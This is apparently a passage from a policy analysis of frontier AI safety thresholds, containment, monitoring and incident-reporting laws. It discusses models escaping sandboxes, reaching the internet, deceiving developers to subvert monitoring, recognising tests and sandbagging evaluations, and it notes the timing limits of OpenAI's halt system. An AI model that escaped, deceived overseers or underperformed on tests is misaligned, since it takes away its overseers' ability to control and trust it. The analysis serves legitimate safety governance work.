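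In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's development. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, the last of which is public release. During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Employees then use the model in their real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this step a large change in risk.

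The model and its safeguards both undergo a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

Containment results matter most in the research stage, before employees start using the model outside its sandbox.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

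The threshold closest to loss of control covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold has no numerical cutoff. A model that can escape a sandbox in a minute would not meet it if nobody relied on the model for important work.

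Anthropic attaches numbers to its threshold for automated AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible main cause.

"Double" here means two years of progress in one. If models normally improve by a factor of g in a year, at the doubled rate they improve by a factor of g². In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so g is 9 and g² is 81.

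Applying the number still requires a lot of judgement. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if other obstacles halved the rate of progress and AI tools doubled it again, the overall rate would be unchanged and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic admits that it has found the threshold difficult to put into practice.

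The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the relevant thresholds, or if it had the required safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite (Anthropic, 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

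This is a serious argument, but it makes the thresholds weaker triggers. Crossing a threshold now mostly requires a strong argument that the risk is low, instead of the list of specific controls it used to require.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model reached one cyber threshold if its help cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. In September 2025, the company replaced this numerical test with a qualitative one, whether the model's help leads to additional harm on a severe scale. For loss of control, the September version describes a model so stealthy and aware of its situation that the company could not rule out that it would seriously undermine human control.

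Elon Musk's company xAI used a benchmark score instead. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required models to give dishonest answers in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The score is easy to check, but it measures a model's tendency to lie, so a model that could easily escape containment would still pass if it answered honestly.

| Developer and version | Threshold | What it depends on | Number |
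|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical cyber ability | Absence of human help | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical self-improvement | Time for a new generation of models, among other signs | One fifth of the 2024 time |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Sabotage | Autonomy, subterfuge and access | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated AI research | Replacing researchers, or the pace of progress | Cost within a factor of 5, or double the pace |
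| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Cyber assistance | Cost and resources saved | Tenfold, dropped in September 2025 |
| xAI, August 2025 | Loss of control | Dishonesty in a test | Below 50% |

### What laws require

Regulators mostly require developers to set thresholds but let them choose what those thresholds are. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names cyber attacks and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, and the code lists self-replication and deception among the possible causes. Companies that sign must define risk tiers in terms of measurable abilities.

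Developers must also file a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), maps the company's practices to the EU code and California's law, with risk tiers for cyber offence and loss of control. It covers released models and some internal models that pose a risk of getting around oversight. Including internal models is important because the incidents of 2026 happened during testing, not in customers' ordinary use.

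California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. TensorFeed reports that the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight.

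The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Developers therefore do not have to report a model's escape in an ordinary containment test.

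New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. CPO Magazine describes an Illinois bill that would set the same deadline and require a yearly outside audit of security safeguards.

None of these rules sets a standard measure of speed or autonomy. The reporting deadlines start only when a developer knows about an incident. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident in August, so even with a five-day deadline, it would have reported the incident about seven months after it happened.

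### OpenAI's Astra

GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of hacking competition, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. The trend was a better reason for this than the 76% itself. If the score kept rising by 49 points every three months, it would reach 100% in about six weeks, and the exercise would no longer measure progress.

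OpenAI published no score for Astra. After a few days of testing in early August 2026, it concluded from the results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and announced this the next day, 7 August. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold as well. The Hugging Face breach contributed to these decisions, so outsiders can't tell how much the cyber results alone would have changed.

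The finding changed the conditions under which OpenAI developed Astra models, but the company has since released them. Outsiders could check very little of the reasoning at the time, because neither announcement gave a benchmark, a token budget or a number of attempts.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold

A system card is a developer's published report of a model's test results and safety assessments. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability.

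In one of those tests, the model had to make a program run faster, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold, more than twice its result with the standard one. Anthropic still judged the model to fall short of the research threshold then in force. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

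The survey was reasonable evidence, because people who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But it included only 16 employees, and their employer had a commercial interest in the answer.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the AI research threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

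It is less clear what the policy then required. Under the policy, a model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable", and outsiders must review any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. That requirement may not apply yet if no existing model has crossed the threshold. The policy's commitments to delay development depend on what competitors are doing.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In August, Anthropic had argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI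 safety monitoring* reports. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause whenever it sees fit, so the November pause looks more like a decision by its leaders than the automatic result of a measurement.

### Safety cases

Both companies now rely more on written arguments. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

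Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. Anthropic lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

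In this kind of argument, a test result supports or undermines a particular claim. Escape scores bear on claims about capabilities, and propensity tests such as Siren bear on claims about misalignment. Speed matters for any claim that staff would interrupt an agent in time.

The strength of an argument depends on whether it needs all of its parts to hold or only one. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If any one of three independent safeguards would prevent the harm and each fails 20% of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

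Safeguards are rarely independent, so the second figure is usually too optimistic. For example, the monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident depended on the model's reasoning, which was mistaken about where the model was.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI has published a response time that could support such an argument. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026, describes a central system for research work that halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), when staff or monitors order a job to stop, it loses permission to request more output from the model. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. The model also stops if Control Room fails or someone tampers with it.

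In the rule P > D + R, the 35-second halt is only the last part of the response time R, which also includes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the total would be 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and the halt would be about 1% of it.

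The response took longer in an actual case on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to check the alert three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after another two and a half hours. It is unclear how much of that time they spent deciding and how much they spent carrying out the halt, which is the only part Control Room shortens.

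OpenAI no longer waits for a person to decide whether to stop a job when a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet. The system stops the job automatically and calls the security staff.

A model that writes 50 tokens per second can still produce 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for several commands. Cutting off its output does not bring back data it has already sent, and may not stop a program it has already started on another machine. The 35-second figure applies only to research work, since OpenAI has separate arrangements for shutting down its public services.

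A response that took an hour would have come in time to stop every successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy range, but too late to stop any of the escapes that Inspect Evals timed in SandboxBench.

### Should a number trigger safeguards?

Setting a numerical threshold before testing makes it harder for a developer to decide afterward that a profitable model falls just short, as it could if the threshold were described vaguely. Employees, regulators and competitors also know what is supposed to happen if a model reaches the threshold, and outsiders can repeat the test.

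OpenAI has proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each agreed threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. One measure would be perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage a company faces if it alone holds back. But OpenAI has not set the exact level, and perplexity measures neither speed nor autonomy.

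In October 2024, Anthropic dropped two quantitative parts of its 2023 policy, preset tests and a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. It argued that preset tests can miss new risks or lead to too much caution, that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

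The growth rates in Anthropic's example show why a fixed buffer is hard to choose. Models that improve ninefold in a year use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months. If the rate of progress doubles, to 81-fold a year, they use it up in about five months. A buffer that gave a developer enough time to build safeguards would no longer do so if progress sped up.

Small choices about counting can also determine whether a model reaches a threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 has two published container-escape scores, 49% and 52%, so with a threshold of 50%, the outcome could have depended on how six missing runs were counted.

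Test conditions can affect the result far more than the method of counting does. In Lyptus Research's tests, the larger token budget alone would have put GPT-5.3 Codex past a trigger set at an eight-hour time horizon. A rule can make results comparable by fixing the budget and scaffold in advance. But attackers don't have to respect those limits, and they will spend more as tokens become cheaper. The rule would need regular updates, and each update would reopen the argument about release that the number was meant to settle.

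A developer under pressure might also try to get a low score without making its model safer. It could test the model with a weak scaffold, or release a model that refuses the test tasks but does them when someone phrases the request differently. A low score would then be a poor sign of safety, as GPT-5.2's was in the container-escape tests. Independent evaluators with private tasks could catch some of this by reading the transcripts, but they may still depend on the developer for access and information, as METR partly did with Mythos 5.

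If a threshold is described in words rather than numbers, a developer that wants to release a model can still get around it by deciding that the systems the model broke into weren't hardened enough, or that there weren't "many" of them. A change to a number is at least easier to notice.

Saturation only partly limits a benchmark's use in release decisions. SandboxEscapeBench can no longer rank the best models by tasks solved, but a trigger at 90% would still have worked, because it only needs to go off once. Saturation is a problem at the next threshold, because a developer that has already applied the safeguards for High needs a harder test to tell whether a model is approaching Critical. Without one, it has to rely on expert judgment again.

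A numerical threshold is easier to defend if crossing it leads to more testing, not directly to a decision about release. Anthropic took this approach in 2024 when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" that prompted further evaluation and faster work on safeguards. A false alarm then leads to extra testing instead of a cancelled release, so the developer can set the threshold low.
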